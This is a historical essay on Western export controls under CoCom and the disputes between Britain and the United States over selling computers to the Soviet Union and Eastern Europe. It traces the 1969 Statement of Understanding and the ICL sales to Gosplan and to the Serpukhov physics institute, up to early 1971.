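# US-UK Cooperation on Restricting Computer Exports to the Eastern Bloc, 1949–1994, and Its Lessons for Advanced Chips

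## The Western embargo and how it was run

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was an informal group of Western governments that met in Paris from January 1950 until 1994. Its members agreed not to sell certain goods to communist countries without one another's consent. The embargo covered the Soviet Union and its allies in Eastern Europe (the Eastern Bloc), as well as China and a few smaller communist states in Asia. Members argued little about weapons and nuclear materials but a great deal about civilian goods with military uses. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of the US Congress, reported in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that by the mid-1970s computers made up more than half the value of the exports CoCom allowed by special permission.

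The United States and Britain founded the embargo system with France, but the United States had the stricter policy. British computer companies were looking for customers in the Eastern Bloc, and American firms made many of the components in their machines.

### Origins, 1948–49

The United States began controlling exports for security reasons in March 1948, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Briefing Pamphlet on United States Export Controls* (1955), a guide for visiting foreign officials. The controls covered industrial supplies and equipment of any potential military value bound for Eastern Europe. Officials ranked the goods by strategic importance, embargoed the important ones and left the rest unrestricted. An American embargo achieved little if a European firm could supply the same machine. President Truman sent Averell Harriman to Europe to enlist the allies, according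 to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991). The Berlin blockade, the first Soviet atomic bomb and the communist victory in China, all in 1948–49, strengthened the American case.

The three founding governments settled the general direction among themselves and then approached the others. According to a U.S. State Department telegram, this was still tentative in January 1949, when the Dutch and the Belgians had only just received the American list of goods to ban. The Europeans also asked Britain to hold back its own list, which it had to publish once it put the items under control, until they had studied it. In July the Commonwealth secretary, Noel-Baker (1949), reported in *Noel-Baker to Australian Government* that Britain had required licences for "list 1A" goods since April and was generally stopping them from reaching Eastern Europe. List 1A was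 the American label for goods to prohibit outright, and list 1B for goods to restrict, according to an editorial note to a 1949 telegram from the American official Magruder.

Several of the smaller countries doubted that the embargo was legal, or feared for their neutrality, so the talks stayed secret. The negotiators finished the framework in November 1949, and CoCom began operating on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Sweden and Switzerland, which could have supplied the Eastern Bloc instead, stayed outside CoCom but cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

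### A committee without a treaty

CoCom was not founded on a treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the founders had ever put their understanding in writing. They had probably made a gentlemen's agreement to follow whatever licensing rules they could all accept. The CIA's *COCOM Book Cable*, an unclassified briefing from the early 1980s, describes CoCom as having no charter and no standing in international law. It had no power to punish violations. A firm that broke the embargo answered to its own country's courts, and a government that broke it faced only private complaints from the other governments.

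The founders planned two tiers: a Consultative Group of ministers to set policy and CoCom to carry it out. The ministers soon stopped meeting, which left the work to mid-level diplomats and technical specialists in continuous session in Paris. During the Korean War the members added a China Committee with stricter rules for trade with China and North Korea, but they dropped the extra restrictions in 1957.

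CoCom was secretive by design. According to *The East-West Trade Policies of America's CoCom Allies*, a companion study by the Office of Technology Assessment, it occupied a section of the American embassy in Paris and was not listed in the city's telephone directory. French officials maintained that the public did not know France belonged. West German officials thought the organisation would probably collapse if parliaments had to ratify it, because members would then have to defend the embargo in open debate. As late as 1988, CoCom rarely disclosed even that it had met, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*.

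CoCom had no inspectors of its own, so it depended on exporters to report their sales and on governments to pass the cases on. In its briefing, the CIA called this perhaps CoCom's greatest limitation. Members did share information on enforcement. The minutes of *A Meeting of the Sub-Committee on Export Controls 18th-20th November 1958* cover import certificates, in which the buyer's government vouched for an intended import, and delivery verifications, in which it later confirmed that the goods had arrived. The sub-committee also studied diversion, the movement of goods to a forbidden buyer after an apparently lawful sale. In one case before CoCom, an exporter licensed to send 1,000 tons of borax to the Netherlands loaded it on to a Polish ship supposedly heading there.

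### The lists

CoCom kept three lists. The munitions list covered military goods, and the atomic energy list covered fissile materials, reactors and their parts. The industrial list, which generated nearly all the committee's work, covered what officials call dual-use goods. These are nominally civilian items, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers, that also have military potential.

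The industrial list had three grades of control:

| Grade | What a member could do |
|---|---|
| International List I | Sell only with CoCom's permission, case by case |
| International List II | Sell up to a fixed quantity or value, and ask permission for more |
| International List III | Sell freely, but watch how the buyer used the goods and report the sale to CoCom |

List I was the embargo list proper. It had ten groups, from metalworking machinery to rubber, with computers under electronic and precision instruments. CoCom never published it, but anyone could reconstruct most of it from the national lists that some members published.

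The length of the embargo list followed the politics of the time. According to estimates reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, the list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, at the height of the Korean War. It fell to 170 in August 1954 and 118 in July 1958, and stood at 149 in 1976. The count is a crude measure because an item could be a single chemical or a whole class of electronics.

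Members changed the list in periodic reviews, completing seven between 1954 and 1975. Under the 1979 procedure, governments submitted proposals at least four months before a review opened, and any member could respond with a counterproposal. Two rounds of negotiation followed. If every member accepted the resulting draft, it took effect after 60 days. Members judged each item by whether the Soviet Union could make it and what military use the Soviets might find for it.

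Most of this work was slow technical redrafting. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on a review held sometime in 1958–60 records that the members, who then controlled about 120 items, deleted five, added five, and redefined or left unchanged another 44. They could not agree on five items, all in electronics.

### How an exception request travelled

A firm that wanted to sell a List I item needed an exception, a one-time permission from CoCom. In the 1970s, a British computer maker began with an informal conversation at the Department of Trade, which had inherited the work from the Board of Trade. Officials encouraged firms to consult them before applying, so both sides usually knew the answer by the time the application went in. The department then discussed the application with an interdepartmental committee. Officials weighed CoCom's rules, national security and the risk of diversion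 against the effect on British jobs. They handled about 1,000 applications a year and took a month, on average, to decide. If they approved, the case went to CoCom, and also to Washington if the product contained American technology.

The delegates in Paris met once a week to consider exceptions. Each had to obtain his government's view, and the rules allowed 18 days for a decision. A case still open after that came up again automatically two weeks later, and the requesting government could then extend it a week at a time. Decisions had to be unanimous, so one member's objection blocked the sale.

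Members approved the great majority of requests, but approval could be slow, and the delays arose most often in the United States. The State Department passed each request to a working group with members from State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA advising. If they disagreed, the case went up through two higher committees. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, examined 76 requests from 1977. It found that the United States reserved its opinion more often and for longer than other members, and that some American export control officials did not know the deadlines existed. Some allied businessmen suspected that Washington was deliberately holding up competitors. Others blamed the cumbersome review process, and this evidence suggests that the process was enough to explain the delays.

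CoCom's members never quite settled how binding an objection was. The question came up in January 1959, when they were rewriting the test for exceptions. CoCom's *Record of Discussion on the Revision of the Strategic Export Controls* (1959) shows that Britain had proposed letting the exporting country decide after taking full account of the committee's views, while the United States had proposed requiring unanimous agreement. The two delegations, with Belgium, produced a joint text that avoided the question. It allowed an exception only when refusal risked damage to the exporting country's economic, political or social well-being serious enough to override the security considerations.

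The British delegate accepted the text but stated for the record that the decision to export belonged only to the exporting country, as it always had. The Italian and Japanese delegates agreed, and the Danish delegate said his government would too if the new wording was adopted. The American delegate replied that he would not deny any country's sovereign right, but unanimity had been fundamental to the committee's work and breaches could endanger the controls. The West German delegate agreed with the British on the law but expected practically no departures from what he called the "unwritten rule" of unanimity.

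His forecast was roughly right. CoCom tolerated "national interest exceptions", in which a government went ahead with an export the committee had refused, but a State Department official counted only about twelve in thirty years. More often, a government with a difficult case bypassed the committee and dealt with its allies at the highest level, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

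Britain also redrafted CoCom's procedure for minor shipments in July 1959, according to the committee's *Record of Discussion on the Review of the Strategic Export Controls* (1959). Under the British text, a government could submit a case when it was itself satisfied that the sale had no security consequence. The American delegate complained that governments would no longer have to demonstrate this to the committee. The chairman proposed a compromise that kept the British sentence, and the American delegate accepted it, subject to his government's approval.

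### British law and American law

CoCom had no legal force, so the embargo depended on each member's national law. Britain relied on an emergency statute, the Import, Export and Customs Powers (Defence) Act of 1939. Parliament had passed it to save shipping space and foreign exchange in the war against Germany, and governments kept it in force afterwards. According to *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history drawn from British archives, officials also used its powers to keep works of art in the country, protect the balance of payments and restrict the export of live horses.

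British ministers implemented the embargo through Strategic Goods (Control) Orders laid before Parliament, and the *Board of Trade Journal* printed the lists for exporters. The 1966 version filled 15 pages of fine print, with more than 240 industrial sub-categories and 13 forbidden destinations. It included a warning in bold type that the controls would fail if manufacturers revealed know-how about embargoed equipment, and that visiting technicians and students in British factories posed a danger.

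The Board of Trade made the policy and Customs and Excise enforced it. They coordinated so poorly that in 1953 a Board official complained of having learned about a prosecution from the newspapers. Most recorded prosecutions concerned goods unrelated to the Cold War, notably smuggled diamonds. The archives contain perhaps two clear cases of strategic goods bound for communist countries: a special alloy for radio valves that went to Hungary and parts for naval diesel engines that reached China. The small number of prosecutions is weak evidence of how well firms obeyed, because it fits both good compliance and poor detection. The sales that most affected relations with Washington were ones Britain considered legal.

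The United States controlled exports under a statute written for the purpose, the Export Control Act of 1949, which gave the president power to restrict exports to conserve scarce materials, further foreign policy and protect national security. The Commerce Department ran the licensing. Wallerstein and Snyder point out that the executive had wide discretion over what to control, with little public comment and almost no judicial review. It used that discretion to keep a national list longer than CoCom's. American officials regarded the CoCom controls as a minimum, and where the United States was an important supplier of an item, they might ask friendly governments for assurances that they would not ship it to the Eastern Bloc either.

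In 1951 Congress passed the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act, which required the United States to stop aid to any country that sold embargoed goods to the communist states. The president could waive the penalty if ending aid would clearly harm American security, and no president ever cut off aid under the Act. When an ally did make such a sale, a CoCom exception served as the grounds for a waiver, so the United States could avoid punishing the ally by consenting to the exception in Paris.

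Of the embargo's instruments, re-export control would matter most for computers. Under this American rule, goods of US origin, or foreign goods with US parts, need a US licence when someone resells them from another country. The Commerce Department called the early form "destination control" in its 1955 pamphlet. A buyer abroad could not re-export American goods unless the United States would have allowed the same shipment to go directly without an individual licence. Carriers could deliver the goods only to the approved destination, and the shipping papers for controlled goods had to carry a warning saying so.

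An American court could not easily reach a foreign company that ignored these rules, but the Commerce Department could bar the company from dealing in American exports. Losing that supply would be a heavy penalty for a manufacturer that depended on American components. The historians Epstein, Link and colleagues (2022) note in *Roundtable XXIV-8* that if one component of a complex product drew on American research, the United States claimed a right to regulate the product's sale between two foreign parties. Britain had no comparable hold over American exports, and by the 1980s its government was protesting openly.

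### Why the two governments differed

Britain came out of the war short of money and dependent on trade. It needed Soviet timber to build houses and could offer machinery and commodities from the empire in return, which helped protect sterling. It also had large commercial interests in China. The Wanganui Chronicle (1949), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that these interests made the British reluctant to accept the long American list, and that the British believed tight restrictions on trade with communist areas would disrupt the whole world economy. British governments wanted strategic controls, but with a short list of restricted goods. By 1959 the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, was considering leaving CoCom.

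American policy began from containment, the aim of checking Soviet expansion. In December 1952 the council of NATO, the Western military alliance, decided to favor the quality of its forces over their size, since it could not match the Eastern armies in numbers. Wallerstein and Snyder argue that this choice committed the alliance to denying technology to the other side, because better weapons are an advantage only while the opponent lacks them. The United States could also afford the policy, because its economy was far stronger than those of its allies and it did not need the Eastern market.

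For a time, American aid was worth more than Western Europe's trade with the East. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the two using figures from the Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson. In the table below, trade is Western Europe's exports to Eastern Europe plus its imports from there.

| Year | US aid to Western Europe ($ billion) | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe ($ billion) |
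|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 1950 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 1951 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1952 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1953 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 1954 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 1955 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

In 1949 American aid to Western Europe was worth more than three times the region's two-way trade with the Eastern bloc, and a government would have been foolish to risk the aid for the trade. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. The aid had also gone from entirely economic in 1949 to more than two-thirds military by 1953. The comparison is rough, because the figures cover Western Europe as a whole rather than Britain alone, and two-way trade overstates what exporters stood to lose. Exports to the East alone came to $1.1 billion in 1955, still well below the aid.

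Adler-Karlsson concluded that fear of losing American aid had pushed the Europeans into the embargo, and the Office of Technology Assessment likewise credits American economic leverage with holding CoCom together in its first years. That seems right, but it does not explain why Britain stayed for decades after the aid had shrunk. British officials expected that without CoCom each country's exporters would try to outbid the others in Eastern markets, and they doubted that other governments would be as scrupulous as their own. They therefore preferred to keep a common list and worked to shorten it.

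### Why a computer was hard to class

Shortening the list was easiest where a product's design made its use plain. Computers were harder to judge because they are general-purpose machines that run whatever program the owner loads. The same model can calculate a steelworks' payroll or the path of a missile. An official in London or Washington could learn a computer's speed and storage capacity from its technical description, but not what the buyer would do with it.

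That left two things to regulate, the machine's power and the customer's conduct. Neither cleanly separated civil from military use, because weather forecasters and weapons designers both wanted fast computers, and a customer could sign a promise of peaceful use and later break it.

Technical progress made it harder to maintain any boundary between controlled and uncontrolled goods. A British Treasury official observed that the embargo covered more and more civilian goods as technology advanced. CoCom listed transistors and then integrated circuits as advanced electronics, and when manufacturers built them into ordinary products, those products came under control too. One British complaint was that CoCom would still be listing integrated circuits when they were as common as lamps.

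American officials also argued that the Soviet Union could not mass-produce reliable equipment and had to build its most powerful computers at great expense, so looser Western controls would help it make up a military shortfall. By this reasoning, the buyer's intentions hardly mattered. British officials accepted an embargo only as a defensive measure, and they thought this argument came dangerously close to economic warfare.

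## The first computer controls and the 1969 understanding between London and Washington

### Computers join the embargo list

Gong (2025), in *Computers for China*, dates CoCom's first controls on computer sales to 1958. CoCom cut its embargo list to 118 items that year, so it added computers while removing many other goods. Britain had pressed for the cuts, and the US National Security Council (1958) discussed a British proposal for drastic reductions that February. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles did not want simply to adopt Britain's list of goods to decontrol, but he saw little point in fighting for every item.

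Controls on computers affected Britain more than most other allies. Goodman writes in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* that by the early 1950s Britain was a strong second to the United States in computing, ahead of West Germany, France and Sweden.

The members were soon dissatisfied with the 1958 definition, and on 8 December 1959 they discussed replacing it. Electronic computers were Item 1565 on the list, and CoCom's *Coordinating Committee Record of Discussion on Item 1565* (1960) shows that the British delegate rejected the American proposal because it would have put business computers under embargo. His government wanted to lift controls on analogue computers, which solve equations using continuously varying voltages instead of digits, and to write separate rules for digital machines.

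The American delegate argued that computers met all the agreed criteria for an embargo: they were used mainly for military purposes, the Soviet bloc was short of them, and they contained know-how that the Soviets lacked. His evidence on military use was indirect. American firms had built more than 4,000 digital computers, and about two-thirds of them by value did military work, down from a much higher share in the early 1950s. The Soviet Union had built only 400, had similar military problems and lagged well behind in civilian computing, so he concluded that it must use the overwhelming majority of its machines for military purposes.

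Britain answered with the report of a technical mission that had toured the Soviet Union in May 1959. The visitors had found laboratories working on automatic control for steelworks, gas pipelines and power lines. The Soviet research groups were much larger than British ones, and the visitors expected that within a few years Soviet industry would overtake British industry in applying automatic control.

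Neither delegation had a count of Soviet computers by use. The Americans had extrapolated their figure from American history, while the British mission had visited civil laboratories and could not have learned how many machines the Soviet military had. The Americans had better evidence about production. Soviet publications reported serious difficulties in manufacturing computers, and Soviet buyers were trying to obtain them in the United States and Europe. A country could be strong in theory and still fail to produce machines in series. The American delegate mentioned a well-known Western manufacturer that had worked for years on an advanced design without finishing a prototype.

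The French delegate asked why the committee should embargo European equipment that was less advanced than the Soviet Union's own. The West Germans wanted a definition that officials could apply without argument, and noted that the American one would catch every type of computer made in Germany in the previous ten years. They also disliked the British proposal because its cut-off date disadvantaged countries that had started making computers later. They suggested considering operating speed instead. The committee kept the 1958 definition for the time being and agreed to try again in 1960. The American delegate asked governments not to take advantage of the delay by selling more computers to the East.

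Edward Heath, then the minister responsible for trade, told Parliament that a new definition had come into force in May 1961, according to *Electronic computers* (1963) in Hansard, the official record of debates. The *Board of Trade Journal* published the embargo list for British exporters on 28 September 1962, and the Board made a small amendment to the list on 26 October (Hansard, 1963). When an MP asked in April 1964 for the terms on high-capacity computers, a minister referred him to the September 1962 issue (Hansard, 1964).

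One test was the number of memory stores, the separate units in which a computer held its data. A machine with more than twelve was under embargo, while one with twelve or fewer could go east if it passed the other tests. Leslie Hale, a Labour MP, told Heath that one of Britain's most efficient computers had thirteen, and asked whether the limit had been chosen to exclude Atlas, a very fast machine that Ferranti had developed with Manchester University. Heath did not respond to the point about Atlas, but said that the number of stores was not the sole criterion and that the rules were not interfering with non-strategic trade. Another MP replied that an electronics firm in his constituency had laid off eighty men for lack of orders, although he did not blame the embargo in particular. The number of stores was easy for officials to check, but it was a poor guide to what a computer could do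 because it took no account of speed.

### What Britain sold in the 1960s

Several early British cases concerned Poland, which CoCom treated more leniently than the rest of the Eastern Bloc. In July 1959 no member objected to the sale of an analogue computer there, according to CoCom's *Coordinating Committee Record of Discussion on United Kingdom Proposal to Export* (1959). Approval for another analogue machine, a "Short", took a week longer in April 1960 because the American delegate was waiting for instructions. CoCom's *Coordinating Committee Record of Discussion on a United Kingdom Proposal to Export* (1960) shows that most of the delegates who gave a reason for agreeing mentioned Poland's special status.

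Britain proposed exporting two more computers to Poland that September, this time for educational use. The United States again had no objection. According to CoCom's *Coordinating Committee Record of Discussion on Proposed United Kingdom Export of Computers* (1960), only the Dutch delegate reserved his position, because he wanted to know the machines' speed, type and capacity and whether they used transistors or valves. One would expect a committee trying to control computing power to ask these questions, but the other members were content to decide on the destination and the stated use.

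Sales to Moscow and Beijing met more resistance. *Swimming with the coelacanth*, citing the historian Frank Cain, lists British computer sales to the Soviet Union in 1961 and to China in 1965 and 1966 that the United States opposed. Macmillan had considered leaving CoCom in 1959, but Britain stayed and kept arguing its cases there.

LEO Computers, which had grown out of the Lyons teashop business, was among the British firms that looked for Eastern customers. The LEO Computers Society (2020) describes this as perhaps the company's bravest and least known move. The Register's *Blighty's revolutionary Cold War teashop computer* (2013) says the Eastern venture was not enough to offset the global scale of IBM, which dominated the world market. LEO merged with the computer business of English Electric in 1963.

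International Computers and Tabulators (ICT), another British manufacturer, had delivered five of its 1900-series computers to Czechoslovakia by February 1968 and had an order for a sixth, for a total of nearly £2 million, according to Hansard (1968). Ferranti sold the Czechs a much smaller machine, an Argus 500, for £18,000. In 1969 Ferranti signed marketing contracts with a Czech institute for industrial management and automation that it hoped would bring in more than £250,000.

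By early 1970 Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, had an English Electric System 4/50, a medium-sized model in its range, according to a Times cutting in the CIA's *Inquiry from Mr. George Murphy, Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1971), a file on British computer sales to communist countries. Another cutting in the file puts total British sales in the Soviet Union at just under 30 machines and calls that figure remarkable. It was more than known competitors had sold, but few compared with the 32,000 computers the Soviet Union planned to install by the mid-1970s.

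### ICL and its American parts

In 1968 ICT and English Electric's computer business merged to form International Computers Limited (ICL), bringing nearly all of Britain's computer manufacturing into one company. The British government wanted a national champion that could compete with IBM. According to Gong, it had already been paying about half of private firms' research costs through the Advanced Computer Technology Project. ICL needed exports, and the Soviet Union was a promising customer. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010) describes a 1967 resolution in which the Soviet leadership made imported computers part of its plan to expand computer production.

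ICL inherited the 1900 series from ICT and System 4 from English Electric. System 4 particularly appealed to Soviet buyers. English Electric had derived it from the Spectra 70, an American computer from RCA that copied the design of IBM's System/360. The Chessprogramming wiki's *ICL 4-70* explains that this made System 4 compatible with IBM's machines, which were politically difficult to buy. The System 4/70, a larger model than the 4/50, cost about £600,000 in 1968.

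ICL's computers contained parts from at least six American companies: Motorola, RCA, Fairchild, Lockheed, Bryant and Control Data. The United States could therefore block a sale through its re-export controls as well as by objecting in Paris. Britain could in principle have ignored an objection in Paris, but defying a US refusal to allow re-export was harder because ICL needed more American parts for its next machines.

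British manufacturers suspected that the Americans were using these powers for commercial advantage. In January 1968 the Conference of the Electronics Industry, which represented nine trade associations, told officials that the embargo list should be scrapped. Its members feared that American companies wanted to keep items on the list until they were ready to sell to Eastern Europe themselves. There was also a suspicion that American companies had taken a contract from the British aircraft firm Fairey after Britain referred the case to CoCom. These were only suspicions, but a firm that applied for an exception had to tell foreign governments what it was selling and to whom, so the second helps explain why ICL later tried to hide the size of its Soviet plans.

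The British government was reluctant to discuss the American position in public. In October 1968 an MP asked what Washington had done to prevent British computer sales to Eastern Europe, how much trade Britain had lost, and whether CoCom would compensate countries for lost exports. Tony Benn, the minister of technology, replied only that the controls were international and that he could not reveal what individual countries had said (Hansard, 1968).

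### The Statement of Understanding of June 1969

At a CoCom meeting in November 1968, the British delegate proposed a general easing of controls on computers not intended for space exploration or weapons development. He argued that computers had spread into ordinary work everywhere and that communist countries needed them for tasks such as mineral prospecting and censuses. According to Gong, the American delegate replied that those countries might use advanced computers to design nuclear weapons and deliver missiles.

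The two governments began direct talks in January 1969. That month London told the State Department that it would accept tighter limits on component technology and on the equipment for making computers, but was "not in the mood" to restrict finished machines. By June the talks had produced a Statement of Understanding. *Swimming with the coelacanth* quotes British records that give its main terms.

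Under the first of these terms, Britain could continue to export all but the most powerful computers. This gave British firms most of what they wanted, because their Eastern business was mainly in small and medium-sized machines. The largest machines remained subject to CoCom's cut-offs, the technical limits above which a computer needed an exception.

In return, Britain would export no computer technology or know-how. It had already offered much of this in January, and it warned manufacturers in its published embargo list against revealing technical information. The promise was still a concession, because Eastern customers wanted to learn to make computers as well as own them. In the Commons in February 1968, the Conservative MP David Price had called it an illusion that Britain could sell much sophisticated equipment without letting the customer manufacture some of it. Jeremy Bray, the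 minister who answered him, said that Eastern customers were already making parts of some systems under licence.

The United States, for its part, agreed not to try to block exports to Britain of the essential computer components on which the whole British industry depended, though it kept its re-export controls. This commitment was perhaps the most valuable term for ICL.

The last part of the understanding dealt with machines above the cut-offs. The United States undertook "to consider favourably a small number" of them, on five conditions:

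- Diversion to military purposes was unlikely.
- The computer did not greatly exceed any of the embargo's technical limits.
- There were assurances of peaceful use.
- The stated use was clearly related to the computer.
- Measures for verification and reporting were in place.

The fourth condition tested whether the customer's account was plausible, and a buyer that asked for far more computing power than its declared work required would fail. The third and fifth were early forms of what officials later called end-use safeguards, the conditions meant to keep an exported computer in peaceful use. In 1959 the members had argued about what the Soviet Union generally did with computers. Together, these conditions let British and American officials ask what a particular institution would do with the computer it wanted to buy, and how anyone would find out if it did something else.

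Cain argues in *Computers and the Cold War* that Washington let Britain sell its slower computers in the East to keep it engaged in CoCom, while strictly controlling the faster ones. The terms fit this interpretation well, but they also fit the simpler explanation that each side gave up what it valued less. The Americans worried most about powerful machines and know-how, and most of Britain's trade was in neither.

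### Two readings of the same text

British officials soon complained of "a wide divergence in interpretation", which the wording of the understanding had made likely. The United States had promised only to consider cases favourably, not to approve them, so a British official might think a case was settled when his American counterpart thought it was still open to discussion. The two governments could also disagree in good faith about whether diversion was "unlikely" or a limit "greatly" exceeded.

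In February 1970, the Americans questioned the sale of a British analogue computer, the HS7-6D, to the Soviet Union because they were concerned about its end-use. Britain had wanted to remove export controls on analogue computers altogether in 1959. Such disputes often depended on intelligence about the customer, which put Britain at a disadvantage. A British official wrote in May 1970 that his side was seldom likely to win an argument with the Americans on pure intelligence, because the Americans had far greater resources and their intelligence agencies tended to take a narrower view.

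The ban on know-how was also less clear in practice than on paper. By 1970 ICL had licensed all the software for its 1900 series, along with reprints of its manuals, to Elwro, a state-owned computer maker in Poland, for use with the Polish Odra 1304 computer. The Times expected the licence to help ICL, since Poles who learned the software on a slower Polish computer might later want a faster British one. But it also gave a communist manufacturer a library of programs it had not had to write. The understanding left open questions such as whether this software was a product or know-how.

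### The Gosplan sale

The first big test came within six months. In the winter of 1969 ICL's chairman, John Wall, made what he called a "brief but decisive" visit to Moscow, where he met the ministers responsible for computers. He reported to Benn on 8 December that ICL had reached the critical stage. He believed that if ICL succeeded, it could persuade the Soviets to base their new range of commercial computers, the R series, on System 4 instead of IBM's design, and could win substantial further business. In figures it had given the Soviet government, ICL envisaged orders worth £50–100 million from the whole of Eastern Europe over five years.

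These were ICL's own figures, and the Soviets had not committed to buying on that scale. At roughly £600,000 for a System 4/70, the lower figure would have paid for more than eighty large computers. ICL and its predecessors had sold fewer than thirty machines of all sizes in the Soviet Union. The company's managing director, Arthur Humphreys, was more cautious than Wall when he gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 1970. He said that Soviet customers often insisted on ordering items that the embargo did not permit, so ICL was often unsure whether it had won an order. He said the company might or might not get substantial Soviet business in the next two or three months.

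The plan for the R series was also hard to reconcile with the June understanding. For Soviet factories to build their own computers based on the System 4 design, ICL would presumably have had to give them some of the technology that Britain had just agreed not to export. The two governments did not have to confront this, because the immediate request was for finished machines.

Wall wrote that everything depended on getting CoCom's approval for two computers, one for Gosplan and one for the Institute of Automation in Moscow. He was anxious that IBM should "get no inkling" of the plan, since he was sure it would use all its influence in Washington to delay the licences. ICL needed the American government's consent for a sale meant to keep an American company out of the Soviet market, and it relied on other American companies for the parts.

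Prime Minister Harold Wilson agreed with Wall. According to a letter of 10 December, he wanted "maximum pressure" on the Americans to approve the licences before Christmas, without revealing the full extent of ICL's hopes in case this alerted IBM. If Washington refused, a Cabinet committee was to consider whether to export the machines anyway. The secrecy weakened Britain's best economic argument, that computer exports mattered far more to Britain than to the United States, because British diplomats could not say how large the trade might become.

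On the same day, the Foreign Office telegraphed another argument to the embassy in Washington: "we must play on their fears of undermining COCOM" if American policy alienated foreign governments and industries. British officials judged that the United States would rather relax the rules for one sale than put the whole embargo at risk. France had recently shown that the risk was real. Its national computer company, CII, wanted to export computers to Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Romania and to manufacture them there, and France had gone ahead in Romania without CoCom's approval.

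British and American officials held further talks on computers in London in February 1970. That month, The Times reported that the Board of Trade had still not granted licences for four large British computers. According to the newspaper, two were System 4/70s to replace Gosplan's existing 4/50. The other two, ICL 1906As for a physics institute at Serpukhov, near Moscow, caused a much more serious dispute. The newspaper had also heard unofficial reports that the American firm Burroughs had sold the Soviet Union five computers larger and faster than any the West had yet exported there. Another cutting in the CIA file says there was no clear evidence of such a sale, but the rumour must have added to British suspicions.

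The Gosplan computer was eventually approved, but the surviving evidence does not settle why. The British threat may have worked, but the sale was also fairly easy to defend under the June understanding, because Gosplan was a civilian planning agency with an obvious need for a large computer and already used a smaller machine from the same range. Holland (1970) reported in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Volume 4, No. 9*, a RAND Corporation publication, that ICL had sold four System 4 configurations to the Soviets for nearly $5.7 million. This was about £2.4 million at the exchange rate of the time, or £600,000 each.

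By then the Soviet Union and its allies had chosen the design that Wall feared, modelling their new range of computers on IBM's machines. IBM was also overtaking ICL in several Eastern European countries. ICL's managers put more of their hopes in the Soviet market, where they could easily find customers for large computers but struggled to get export licences. In October 1970 a Foreign Office minister, Anthony Royle, told Parliament that Britain was still discussing with the United States and other allies how to make computer sales easier, subject to adequate safeguards on how the computers were used, according to Hansard (1970).

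## The sale of two ICL computers to the Serpukhov physics institute, 1970–71

### The accelerator and the order

The Institute of High Energy Physics at Serpukhov, which wanted ICL's two 1906As, had the world's most powerful particle accelerator. This was a proton synchrotron, in which magnets hold protons on a circular path while electric fields speed them up. The protons then strike a target, and physicists study the particles that fly out. The machine dated from 1967 and reached 76 GeV (billion electron volts), more than twice the energy of the next most powerful accelerators, at Brookhaven in New York State and at CERN, the European physics laboratory in Geneva. It remained the most powerful until 1972, when Fermilab in Illinois installed a 400-GeV machine.

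The physicists needed computers to analyse their results. They already had a BESM-6, the largest computer the Soviet Union produced, and an IBM 1800 that CoCom had approved. They wanted the two 1906As, each linked to a smaller ICL 1903A, with sixty teleprinters as terminals. All these computers together would have given Serpukhov slightly less processing power than CERN had. The two 1906As were worth more than £5 million, over twice what the Soviets paid for the four System 4 configurations they bought from ICL in the same period.

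The 1906A was one of ICL's largest computers. According to *ICL 1906A Processor*, the Atlas Computer Laboratory in England connected 38 devices to its 1906A, including magnetic drums, tape units, card readers, line printers and 32 keyboard terminals. The machine's largest disc store held 420 million characters and came from the American firm Bryant, so a similar disc at Serpukhov would have come under US re-export control.

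Soviet buyers were even more interested in the CDC 6600, the flagship of the American Control Data Corporation (CDC). According to *Safeguarding Détente*, a 2022 article by the historian Mario Daniels that the German academic exchange service reprinted (DAAD, 2024), the CDC 6600 was about five times faster than the 1906A and up to 46 times faster than the BESM-6, the best Soviet machine. Those figures would make the 1906A roughly nine times faster than the BESM-6. The gap was smaller in processing data rate (PDR), the measure of computer power in the embargo rules of the 1970s, with the 1906A rated at 44 million bits per second and the BESM-6 at 13 million. By either measure, the sale would have given the institute a computer that Soviet industry could not supply.

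### The American objection

American officials worried that the Soviet Union would use a large computer at Serpukhov for calculations on nuclear tests. In November 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that developed American nuclear weapons, sent the President's Office of Science and Technology a first list of safeguards for such machines. Officials disagreed about whether these would work. In the summer of 1970 the US government refused to license the CDC 6600 for export, and in November it objected in CoCom to the sale of the two ICL 1906As.

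*Swimming with the coelacanth* attributes the veto to the American components in ICL's machines, while Daniels emphasises the fear that the computers would be used for nuclear weapons work. The two accounts are compatible, because the components gave the Americans a second way to block the sale but not a reason to do so. The Americans may also have had a commercial reason, since officials had just turned down an American company and it would have been awkward to let a British one supply the Soviets instead.

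The Daily Express called the American decision "intolerable". Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was also interested in the nuclear side of the case, and by early February 1971 it had asked the CIA about ICL's sales to the Eastern Bloc.

### Heath's appeal to Nixon

Edward Heath, who had answered MPs' questions about the computer embargo in 1963, became prime minister in June 1970. He raised the Serpukhov sale with President Nixon during a visit to the United States that December. Heath later wrote to Nixon, reminding him of what he had told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, at Camp David. According to Heath, Nixon had said that the United States might not want to export such computers itself, but that the trade "meant much more to the smaller British economy", so he would look favourably on the project when it reached him. We have only Heath's account, but he had little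 reason to distort the remark when writing to the man who had made it.

Nixon agreed to have the case re-examined. On 25 January 1971 Kissinger commissioned a study from the Under Secretaries Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials from several departments. In the study, the State Department and some other agencies were willing to approve the sale with safeguards, while the Defense Department and those who sided with it opposed exporting large computers at all.

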